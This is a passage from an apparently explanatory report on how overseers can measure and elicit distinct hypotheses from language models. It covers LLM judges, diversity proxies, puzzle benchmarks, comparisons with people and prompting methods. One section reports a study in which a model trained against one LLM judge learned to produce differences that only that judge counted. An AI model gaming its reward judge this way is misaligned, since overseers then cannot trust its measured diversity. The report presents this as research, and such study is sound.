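An evaluator can also ask a large language model whether two hypotheses are the same. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, though its task differs from that of the judge in a debate. Unlike a similarity score, it can apply a written definition of "different", but its answers may be biased. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87 per cent of the time, even though they had randomised the order. They got better results by having it score each set separately, five times over. Its ratings then matched the preferences of five trained annotators 80.6 per cent of the time on 70 pairs.

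*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison of an LLM judge with the other proxies. The researchers studied correct solutions to mathematics problems, and counted two solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

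To calibrate the judge, the researchers took 80 pairs of solutions from 20 problems. They had provisionally labelled half the pairs as using the same approach and half as using different approaches. Two of 17 annotators then independently labelled each pair. They agreed on 64 pairs (80 per cent), and the researchers settled the other 16. Agreement was 91 per cent in algebra, but 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability.

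The LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85 per cent of the 80 pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 clear cases, but agreed with the researchers' ruling on only six of the 16 disputed ones. The judge was therefore reliable only where people agreed. With early versions of the prompt, it had treated solutions as distinct because of differences in notation and formatting. The final prompt listed such differences as irrelevant and told the judge to merge solutions when in doubt. The researchers developed the prompt on a separate set of pairs, so the 80 pairs were a fair test.

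The older proxies, word overlap and embedding distance, failed for two reasons. First, correct solutions to a problem share a lot of material whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. This overlap was 61.2 per cent in the median problem, and both proxies were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems above the median. Second, rewording misled both proxies. Changes as small as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 could put two versions of one approach further apart than two different approaches.

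Lee and colleagues then tested five proxies on sets of four solutions to see how often each gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. All five distinguished one approach from two reasonably well. They were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four, the comparisons that matter for an assistant that already gives some variety. When the researchers compared individual pairs, embedding distance was the weakest measure for all three models that had written solutions. A method that used a language model to break solutions into steps did no better than counting shared pairs of words.

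Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with embeddings ahead of word overlap. A likely reason is that their sentences described different situations, whereas all the solutions to a mathematics problem are about the same thing. Rival explanations of one event are more like the solutions, so embeddings are probably less reliable for telling them apart than results on everyday sentences suggest.

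Mixing approaches also made answers more accurate. When Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered by majority vote over 16 solutions, it was right 58.1 per cent of the time if all 16 used one approach and 64.9 per cent if they covered four.

### What happens when a model is trained on a proxy

Developers who want more varied answers can reward a model for a high diversity score. Lee and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Every version rewarded correct answers, and some added a bonus for diversity. The table shows the average number of approaches that the GPT-5.2 judge found in 16 correct solutions.

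| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Correct answers and embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Correct answers and low word overlap | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Correct answers and distinct equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches. The bonuses for word and equation diversity kept those two scores up, but mostly by making the model vary its wording within an approach. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6 per cent of the gain in word diversity came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. Two bonuses had small advantages on the 3B model, but these were probably chance, since they fell within the variation between training runs across three random seeds. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also found fewer approaches after every kind of training on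 that model.

Lee and colleagues next tried rewarding the LLM judge's count directly, using a cheaper judge, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It sorted each batch of correct solutions by approach, and a solution earned a larger bonus if few others shared its approach. They tried three bonus formulas on the 3B model, then used GPT-5.2, which was not involved in the training, to count the approaches. It found between 1.43 and 1.50, fewer than the 1.79 after training on correct answers alone.

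GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before the model was trained, but fewer afterwards. With one of the formulas, the Qwen judge's count fell by 18 per cent and GPT-5.2's by 38 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge counted but another judge did not. They ran this experiment on only one small model, so it does not show how often the problem would occur elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to evaluate an assistant with the same judge that helped to train it.

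### A procedure for counting

For a single list of up to about ten hypotheses, the overseer should skip the proxies and ask, for each pair, which check would tell the two hypotheses apart. Ten hypotheses make 45 pairs, and most pairs take seconds to judge. Proxies are worth using to compare assistants, prompts or models across many lists.

Word overlap is good enough for removing near-verbatim copies. Mutual entailment suits answers that make one short claim, such as the name of a disease. For explanations of a sentence or more, an LLM judge is the best choice, provided that its prompt fixes the level of detail and asks for a check that would give different results under the two hypotheses. The prompt must also tell the judge to merge the hypotheses if there is no such check. The judge should compare each pair in both orders. The Vendi score can cheaply track changes over thousands of lists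 if they are of equal length and the evaluator has set baselines. Cost is a weak argument against an LLM judge, as Lee and colleagues paid about $7 to group up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems.

People need to label some pairs before anyone relies on the judge. Lee and colleagues used 80 pairs. For *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five doctoral students each compared 100 pairs of sets of research proposals. At 85 per cent agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 80 pairs and about 5 with 200. A sensible minimum is 100 pairs from the field where the assistant will work, each labelled by two people. About half should be paraphrases, because if nine pairs in ten were distinct, a judge that always answered "different" would score 90 per cent.

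The evaluator should record wrong merges and wrong splits separately. Even a judge that wrongly merges only one distinct pair in twenty would merge about two of the 45 pairs in a list of ten distinct hypotheses, and report about eight hypotheses. If the two people disagree on a third of the pairs, as the annotators did in geometry, the evaluator should refine the definition of "different" before trying to improve the judge.

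Running two proxies on the same lists takes little more effort than running one, and how their results differ can help locate a fault.

| Disagreement | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Word overlap indicates high diversity, but the LLM judge finds few hypotheses | The assistant is rewording the same hypotheses |
| The Vendi score is low, but the LLM judge finds many hypotheses | The hypotheses share a topic, or the judge is splitting too finely |
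| Mutual entailment gives many more groups than the LLM judge | The entries add different details to the same hypotheses |
| Two LLM judges give different counts | The definition is unclear, or training has fitted the assistant to one of the judges |

These are only likely causes. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that semantic entropy correlated inconsistently with word-based measures across three datasets, and attributes this to the measures capturing different kinds of diversity. A measure that was mostly noise would produce the same pattern. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to read a sample of the hypothesis pairs on which the measures disagree and look for a check that would tell the two hypotheses in each pair apart.

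## What models produce when asked for several hypotheses

An overseer can ask an assistant for a list of hypotheses in one conversation, repeat the question in new conversations, or ask several assistants. An assistant can avoid repeating earlier answers only if it can see them, so these approaches may give very different results. Evidence about how fully the answers cover the possible hypotheses comes mainly from puzzles.

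### Puzzles with every answer known

Chen and colleagues built HypoSpace from three kinds of puzzle, each small enough for a program to list the whole admissible set.

- **Causal graphs.** Disturbing one item in a network affects every item downstream of it. The model sees the effects of several disturbances and proposes a diagram of arrows that would produce them.
- **Block structures.** The model sees a grid from above and proposes how many blocks stand on each occupied square. If three squares are occupied and a stack can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible structures.
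- **Boolean formulas.** The model sees whether two parents and their offspring have a trait. It proposes a formula that predicts the offspring's trait from the parents', using operators such as AND, OR and NOT.

Validity is the share of a model's proposals that are valid, and uniqueness is the share that aren't repeats. Recovery is the number of proposals that are both valid and new, divided by M, the size of the admissible set. Suppose a model is asked about the $10 fruit purchase, which has four possible answers, and proposes one orange, one orange again, two oranges and six oranges, with apples making up the rest of the bill. Validity is 3/4 because six oranges cost too much, and uniqueness is 3/4 because one proposal is a repeat. Recovery is 2/4 because only two proposals are both valid and new. Chen and colleagues usually allowed exactly M proposals, so a model could reach full recovery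 only if every proposal was valid and new.

The table gives average recovery, in per cent, at the hardest original setting and on two larger sets that the researchers gave to the three strongest models.

| Model | Graphs with 6 items | 27 block structures | Hard formulas | 160 graphs | 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 48.0 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 47.4 | 72.4 | 64.8 |
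| Grok-4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 36.5 | 57.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 23.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 | – | – |

On the smaller graph and block puzzles, the three strongest models found nearly every valid hypothesis. On the larger ones, all their proposals were still valid, and they missed hypotheses only because they repeated earlier ones. Chen and colleagues describe this as mode collapse, a model's tendency to return to a few favoured outputs when many are possible. The term is rather strong for these results, since GPT-5 found about 114 of the 160 graphs and Grok-4 about 92, and an overseer rarely wants more than ten hypotheses. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better, given how much coverage differed between the weakest and strongest models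 tested.

The researchers also tested the models on real records of whether yeast survived after losing one or two of six genes. They report in their introduction the same mode collapse as in the puzzles, but the results do not show it for the strongest models. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every hypothesis, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 85.7 per cent, and the other three models produced none that fitted. Because all the percentages are multiples of one seventh, the tested set probably had seven hypotheses, although the introduction gives a figure of more than 100.

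### What the formula puzzles measure

Scores were lowest on the Boolean formulas, where the best recovery was 48 per cent. However, HypoSpace counts some formulas as different that the prediction test would count as the same. It merges "x AND y" with "y AND x", but treats "x" and "x AND (x OR y)" as two hypotheses, even though they give the same answer for every pair of parents.

Counting formulas separately when they make the same predictions inflates the admissible set considerably. Two parents who each have or lack a trait make four combinations, and a formula predicts yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of predictions. In one analysis, a single observation left 40 admissible formulas. That observation settles one of the four predictions, so the 40 formulas can make at most 2³ = 8 different sets of predictions. Chen and colleagues regard the formulas as different mechanisms,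 and a geneticist who could measure the intermediate steps might be able to tell apart formulas that make the same predictions, but an overseer who sees only the offspring could not.

The most striking sign of a bias towards simple hypotheses has the same problem. On the hard formulas, at least 96 per cent of each model's valid proposals used three operators or fewer, and no model recovered any of the longer formulas. But formulas with at most two operators can express 14 of the 16 sets of predictions, so most of the longer formulas added nothing that an overseer could check.

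The graph puzzles give better evidence of the bias. Ninety-three per cent of GPT-4o's valid graphs had three arrows or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 96 per cent of the graphs this simple and 66 per cent of those with more arrows. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered at least 98 per cent of both kinds, so not all models show the bias. An overseer using a weaker assistant should still expect it to miss hypotheses that involve several causes.

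Chen and colleagues tested three possible remedies on the formulas. One was raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Going from 0.2 to 1.0 changed recovery from 46.0 to 50.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 23.0 to 24.9 for Claude Opus 4 and from 8.6 to 10.5 for GPT-4o. These changes were smaller than the variation within each setting.

Tripling the number of proposals did not reliably help either. Recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra proposals cannot undo what earlier ones recovered, so the falls must reflect other differences between the runs. The experiment was too noisy to rule out a modest benefit.

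The third remedy was to ask for formulas of each length in turn, which the researchers call complexity-stratified decoding. Recovery rose for four of the seven models, by up to 9.0 points, and fell for the other three, by 19.2 points for DeepSeek-R1. Grok-4 found 17.2 per cent of the longer formulas, having found none before. The researchers divided the attempts among the lengths according to how many admissible formulas had each length, which nobody would know in a real case.

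### One conversation or many

The HypoSpace paper calls a model's proposals independent samples, as if each came from a new conversation, but its puzzle descriptions list the model's earlier proposals among the inputs for the next one.

GPT-5 could hardly have recovered 98.8 per cent of the structures without seeing its earlier proposals, so the descriptions are right. If a model picked one of 27 equally likely structures at random, 27 times, without seeing its earlier picks, the chance of missing any given structure would be (26/27)²⁷, or 36 per cent, and average recovery would be 64 per cent. Unequal probabilities would lower that average. Because the model sees its earlier proposals, HypoSpace tests something close to an overseer saying "give me another one" in a single conversation.

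The paper's mathematical analysis applies to the other situation, in which the overseer asks the same question in N separate conversations. Let p(h) be the probability that the model gives hypothesis h in any one of them. The chance that h appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ

The expected number of distinct hypotheses is the sum of these chances over the whole admissible set. Now suppose that K favoured hypotheses have a combined probability of α. Each favoured hypothesis adds at most 1 to the sum. Each of the others adds at most N × p(h), because the chance of something happening at least once in N tries cannot exceed N times its chance in one try. The probabilities of the others add up to 1 − α, which gives the bound:

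expected number of distinct hypotheses ≤ K + N(1 − α)

If five favoured hypotheses have a combined probability of 99 per cent, 100 conversations give at most 5 + 100 × 0.01, or 6, distinct hypotheses on average. Another 100 conversations raise the limit only to 7. Finding half of a set of 160 would take at least 7,500 conversations, and a hypothesis with zero probability would never appear. An overseer who checked the answers one by one might not notice the problem, because every answer could be valid.

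The bound holds for any source of independent answers, including people. Whether it matters depends on how concentrated a model's answers are, which only experiments can show. An overseer who wants variety from one assistant should still keep the earlier answers in the model's context so that it can avoid repeating them.

### Asking several models

Consulting different models would help if they tended to propose different hypotheses. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, using twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. The test covered 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In ten separate conversations per paper, each model read the paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it. For comparison, the models also had to work out a paper's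 original hypothesis from a summary of its experiments, a task with one right answer.

The researchers compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| Pairs of answers about the same paper | New hypothesis, materials | New hypothesis, biology | Original hypothesis, materials | Original hypothesis, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Different models, same company | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
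| Different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

New hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model. Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, an effective number of hypotheses that gives near-duplicates less weight. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. In biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

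Hypotheses about one topic score low even when they are all distinct, so these numbers are not counts of ideas. Ten distinct hypotheses with similarities of 0.72 and 0.64 would score 3.1 and 3.8, so the measured scores add little information beyond the average similarities. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5 and 7.4.

The prompt also encouraged agreement by requiring each hypothesis to address a gap or open question identified in the paper. Many papers list only a few, and people following the same instruction might well have proposed similar hypotheses too. The experiment gives some reason to expect little from adding models, but finding out how many hypotheses were distinct would require comparing them directly.

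Bisht and colleagues modelled their experiment on *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which studied models' answers to open-ended requests such as writing a slogan or a product description. The earlier study collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared long phrases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

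Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study used too easy a comparison. It compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used as their baseline pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Both teams used the same embedding model as Bisht and colleagues, whose figures for new hypotheses are close to Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline. That baseline comes from other kinds of request, so it is only a rough guide.

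Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model, rather than embeddings, to label each metaphor in 750 answers from 15 newer models. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, and the rest varied widely. By the bound above, ten random answers from that pool would contain at most 1 + 10 × 0.149, or about 2.5, different metaphors on average. Such concentration would seriously limit an overseer who collected hypotheses one conversation at a time. Still, the rarer metaphors show that the models can produce alternatives.

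When models favour similar hypotheses, the harm is greatest if they also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

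The main risk for an overseer is that several assistants omit the same hypothesis. Suppose each of two assistants omits the true explanation in 20 per cent of cases. If their omissions are independent, both omit it in 4 per cent of cases. If one omits it in half of the cases where the other does, both omit it in 10 per cent. A second assistant is still worth consulting, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their omissions were independent. Kim and colleagues measured wrong answers, not omissions from lists, so the rate of shared omissions is unknown.

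### How people compare

People have favourite answers too, so a model's repetition is a disadvantage only if people would repeat themselves less. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares the two directly on a very simple task. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", each eight times. Because the answers were single words, he could count identical ones and avoid the problems of embeddings. In 28 categories, one word accounted for at least 80 per cent of all answers, and 95 per cent of the trees named were oaks.

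Parikh compared models' answers with the first examples that people gave in 20 categories. The most common answer made up, on average, 69 per cent of models' answers and 36 per cent of people's, and models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. In the 14 categories with full human data, he also gave each model a single vote, to match the single answer from each person. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The two tasks were not identical, because the people, American undergraduates from around 2004, were listing as many examples as they could.

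Models that avoided the most common answer also tended to give the same alternative. When they named an inventor other than Edison, 95 per cent of the answers were Tesla. An overseer who asks for "something less obvious" may therefore get the same alternative from several assistants.

Parikh's panel includes the newest models in this evidence, from the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. After separating small models from large ones, he found no general trend across releases towards more or less conventional answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers of all 105 models, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was clearly less conventional. However, the models were asked for answers such as the name of a tree, which is a very different task from explaining why a test passes.

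In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) used a task closer to forming hypotheses. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier studies that each paper built on. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed a new idea. A language model then sorted the human and machine ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

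Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. Between 23 and 39 per cent used synthesis as the main method, compared with 5 per cent of the human ideas. The effective number of kinds of motivation, out of seven, was 6.1 for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers did not make their ideas more like the human ones, and the models' preference for connection and synthesis persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt.

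The human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each set of machine ideas came from one model. A single scientist's ideas might vary just as little. The human ideas had also passed peer review, and the researchers chose the earlier studies by working backwards from the finished paper. The study shows that relying on one model would narrow a whole field's ideas, but it doesn't show that an overseer would get more variety from a colleague than from an assistant.

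*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with research communities. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers from 2026. They broke each proposal into parts, such as its problem and approach, and measured how much of it was absent from similar proposals. The human papers scored between 84 and 88 per cent. How varied a model appeared depended heavily on what it received. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 13 and 19 per cent when given only the field, but between 52 and 63 per cent when given a topic and access to earlier proposals. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 65 and 81 per cent with the same help.

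Although the models' proposals varied, on average they matched the ideas in the human papers only 18 per cent as well as those papers matched one another. The models often identified the same problems as researchers but seldom proposed the same specific approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so most of these were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that researchers had overlooked.

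The studies differ in whether they have a human baseline and how close it comes to an overseer's situation.

| Study | What the models produced | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (HypoSpace) | Successive hypotheses for a puzzle | None, but the full set of answers is known |
| Bisht and colleagues | One new hypothesis per conversation | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | One answer per conversation to an open-ended request | People rated answers but wrote none |
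| Parikh | One-word examples | People's first answers in 20 categories |
| Chen, Zhao and Cohan | One idea per set of earlier studies | Ideas from published papers |
| Zhong and colleagues | Research proposals | Later papers in the same fields |

None of these studies asked a person and a model to list explanations for the same event, which is the comparison an overseer most needs. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the open-ended requests, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

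### Whether preference training causes the narrowing

Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to produce the kind of answer that people rate more highly (preference training). If raters favour familiar answers, preference training could make unusual hypotheses rarer. Bisht and colleagues suggest preference training as an explanation for their results, citing a finding by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) that it reduces the diversity of outputs, but they did not test this explanation. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possibilities.

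Parikh tested the stages separately, using three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The table shows his results as the effective number of answers per category.

| After this stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 9.1 | 8.2 | 15.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Preference training | 2.2 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
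| Reinforcement learning | 2.1 | 2.7 | 8.0 |

In all three models, variety dropped most during supervised fine-tuning. Part of that drop probably reflects the models learning to answer questions at all, since the earliest versions often just continue the text. Later training stages may also have had less effect because little variety remained. Parikh notes that another study, using a different measure, traced the narrowing to preference training. Among the most common answers in each category, the earliest versions already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

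Lee and colleagues found that training without human preferences can also narrow the range of a model's outputs, even when the model is rewarded only for correct mathematics. Preference training is therefore one plausible cause among several, and the evidence does not show that it is the main one.

Less varied output can also be more useful. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured effective semantic diversity, which counts differences in meaning only among outputs that meet a quality standard. Preference-trained models scored higher than models without such training because they produced more outputs that met the standard, though those outputs were no more varied.

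For example, suppose one model gives 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are plausible, all distinct. Another gives 80 plausible hypotheses, of which 30 are distinct. The second model repeats itself more but supplies ten more hypotheses worth checking. High variety had little value on the easiest graph puzzles in HypoSpace, where 83 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's proposals were new, but the model recovered only 24 per cent of the admissible set because most of its proposals were wrong.

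Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, has mixed effects. It made Qwen3-8B's research ideas narrower, as the share that aimed to connect separate lines of work rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Parikh found that it made one-word answers more conventional in 22 of 25 models. Yet in HypoSpace, the models trained for reasoning had much better coverage than the others on the harder puzzles. The most likely reason is that extra reasoning leads to a safe choice when a model is asked for a single answer, but helps it identify what is missing when it can see its earlier proposals.

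## Getting more distinct hypotheses from models

To get more hypotheses than an assistant first offers, an overseer can change how the model picks its words, what input it gets, or what it has to produce. Each of these changes can increase variety without adding useful hypotheses. If the evidence supports only five plausible explanations, an assistant that has to give ten will usually add five that are repeats or padding. A gain in variety therefore means little unless someone has also checked the quality of the extra hypotheses.

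### Raising the temperature

The simplest method is to ask the same question in several separate conversations at a higher temperature. A model gives every possible next word a probability p. A temperature of T changes each p to p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more likely.

Raising the temperature also makes nonsensical words more likely. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.99, and 1,000 nonsensical words share the remaining 0.01 equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of choosing a nonsensical word from 1 per cent to 76 per cent.

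In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) counted the distinct hypotheses GPT-4o-mini produced on puzzles that ask for the rule turning some inputs into outputs. The model wrote each hypothesis as a program, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs. At a temperature of 1, its 32 attempts at a problem it failed to solve contained only 7.9 different programs on average. Raising the temperature increased variety up to about 1.33, but accuracy stopped improving at 1.0. At 1.67 and above, many responses contained no usable program. Restricting the model to its more probable words fixed that but produced no more variety than a temperature of 1.33 had.

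In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded responses from the open model GPT-OSS-120B that fell below 95 per cent of the average quality of its ordinary answers, then calculated the Vendi score of the rest. For everyday chat requests, the score rose from 2.41 at a temperature of 1 to a maximum of 3.46. For stories, it fell from 5.25 to 0.03 at the most extreme setting, because hardly any met the quality threshold.

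Asking for hypotheses in separate conversations is fast because the conversations can run at the same time. Raising the temperature too far produces garbled text, but the share of plausible hypotheses may start to fall well before that. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 also do not let users change the temperature when extended reasoning is on.

### One list, or one hypothesis at a time

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compares using separate conversations to two methods that let the model see its earlier answers. In enumeration, the model writes several answers in one pass. In iteration, it writes one answer per request, with the answers so far included in each request. The test used school mathematics problems, which have one right answer but several ways to reach it. The table shows the percentage of different arithmetic steps in a set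 of solutions, followed by the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Separate conversations | Enumeration | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 / 91 | 56.1 / 90 | 60.0 / 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 / 91 | 64.1 / 90 | 79.8 / 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 / 94 | 57.1 / 92 | 59.3 / 73 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.7 / 92 | 61.2 / 90 | 55.6 / 89 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.7 / 89 | 64.5 / 73 | 62.0 / 87 |

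Both methods gave more varied solutions than separate conversations did, but the results do not show which of the two is better. The enumeration prompt did not specify how many solutions to give, and the models gave 2.3 to 3.9 per problem, compared with 4.2 to 5.0 for the other methods. A shorter list has fewer chances to repeat a step, which makes enumeration look better than it would with lists of equal length.

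Accuracy fell sharply in two cases. In one of them, Qwen3-14B's accuracy dropped from 94 to 73 per cent when it used iteration, while the number of different final answers per problem rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Each problem has only one right answer, so the additional answers were mistakes or formatting errors. An overseer who looked only at variety would have counted them as an improvement.

Enumeration takes the least compute of the three. Suppose the evidence takes up 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and each hypothesis takes 100. A model that lists ten hypotheses in one response reads the evidence once, which is 2,000 tokens. In ten separate conversations, it reads 20,000 tokens. Iteration also repeats the earlier hypotheses in each request, which adds 100 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 4,500 tokens, for a total of 24,500. Its requests also have to run one after another.

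Lists have also done well with newer models. Geng and colleagues found that asking for a list often beat every other existing method they tried, once they tuned the number of items per list. Lists worked less well for long outputs such as stories, because only a few fit in one response. But a hypothesis usually takes only a sentence or two.

A list of explanations is failing when later entries add details to earlier ones or become far-fetched. Asking for "up to ten" explanations and telling the assistant to stop when no others fit the evidence reduces the pressure to pad the list. Asking for explanations one at a time can fail in the same way, but the overseer can stop at the first bad one.

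### Concepts first, hypotheses second

Lee, Koh and colleagues developed a method they call Mixture of Concepts, which separates the search for variety from the writing of hypotheses:

1. The model sees the evidence and lists several simple concepts that might help to explain it.
2. In a separate request for each concept, the model sees the evidence again, with the concept as a hint, and writes a hypothesis.
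3. A program checks which hypotheses fit the evidence.

In one puzzle, the hidden rule was to return the length of a list of numbers. The hint "arithmetic operations" led to a wrong hypothesis, and "counting or length-based operations" led to the right one. The researchers compared the method with separate conversations on four sets of problems, with eight hypotheses per problem.

| Model | Different hypotheses out of 8, without and with concepts | Problems solved (per cent), without and with concepts |
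|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.21 → 4.58 | 39.2 → 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 → 4.71 | 47.6 → 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.58 → 5.58 | 39.6 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.81 → 4.53 | 43.7 → 47.8 |

The gain was at most one additional hypothesis in eight. But the researchers counted hypotheses by what they predict, so this is better evidence for an overseer than a larger gain in embedding distance would be. The hints had little consistent effect when the model wrote only one hypothesis, so most of the improvement probably came from variety rather than better reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini, two hypotheses per concept worked best. With 32 hypotheses, it solved 52.0 per cent of problems when it wrote two for each of 16 concepts, 47.8 per cent when it wrote one for each of 32 concepts, and 45.4 per cent without concepts.

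The method needs one extra request and slightly longer prompts. The researchers did not compare it with asking for a list of hypotheses directly, which is simpler and may work just as well. The method resembles the stratified prompting that Chen and colleagues tried on their formula puzzles, with mixed results. In the coding case, the concepts could be the code, the test, the test's inputs, the machine that ran the test and chance. The method is failing when the model builds a hypothesis around a concept that has no connection to the evidence.

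Geng and colleagues take the idea further with Gacha Decoding. The model first names several decisions that will shape its answer, such as a story's setting and main character. It lists options for the first decision, and a random-number generator outside the model picks one. This repeats for each remaining decision, with the model listing options that suit the choices so far. Finally, the model drafts several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer.

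With Claude Opus 4.8 and everyday chat requests, Gacha Decoding needed about 55 answers to match the variety of 256 answers from lists. It needed 23 to match 256 from randomly assigned personas, 12 for verbalized sampling (asking for answers with probabilities) and 7 for prompts containing a random string of characters. Of these four simpler methods, lists therefore gave the most variety and random strings the least.

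They do not show that Gacha Decoding is more efficient than asking for a list. With five decisions, the model takes eight steps to write one answer, whereas it can list several in one step. Random choices are also safer in fiction than in hypotheses, because any story can be set in ancient Rome, but a random combination of causes may contradict the evidence.

When the model picked from its own options instead of leaving the choice to the outside generator, the quality-checked Vendi score fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model favoured options near the middle of the list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) concerns the same weakness. In one of its test prompts, a model is told that it gave the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs, far from the target distribution. An overseer should therefore follow up every option on a short list,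 or roll real dice to pick one, instead of asking the assistant to choose at random.

### Asking for probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking for five answers, drawn either from the full range of possible answers or only from those with a probability below 0.10.

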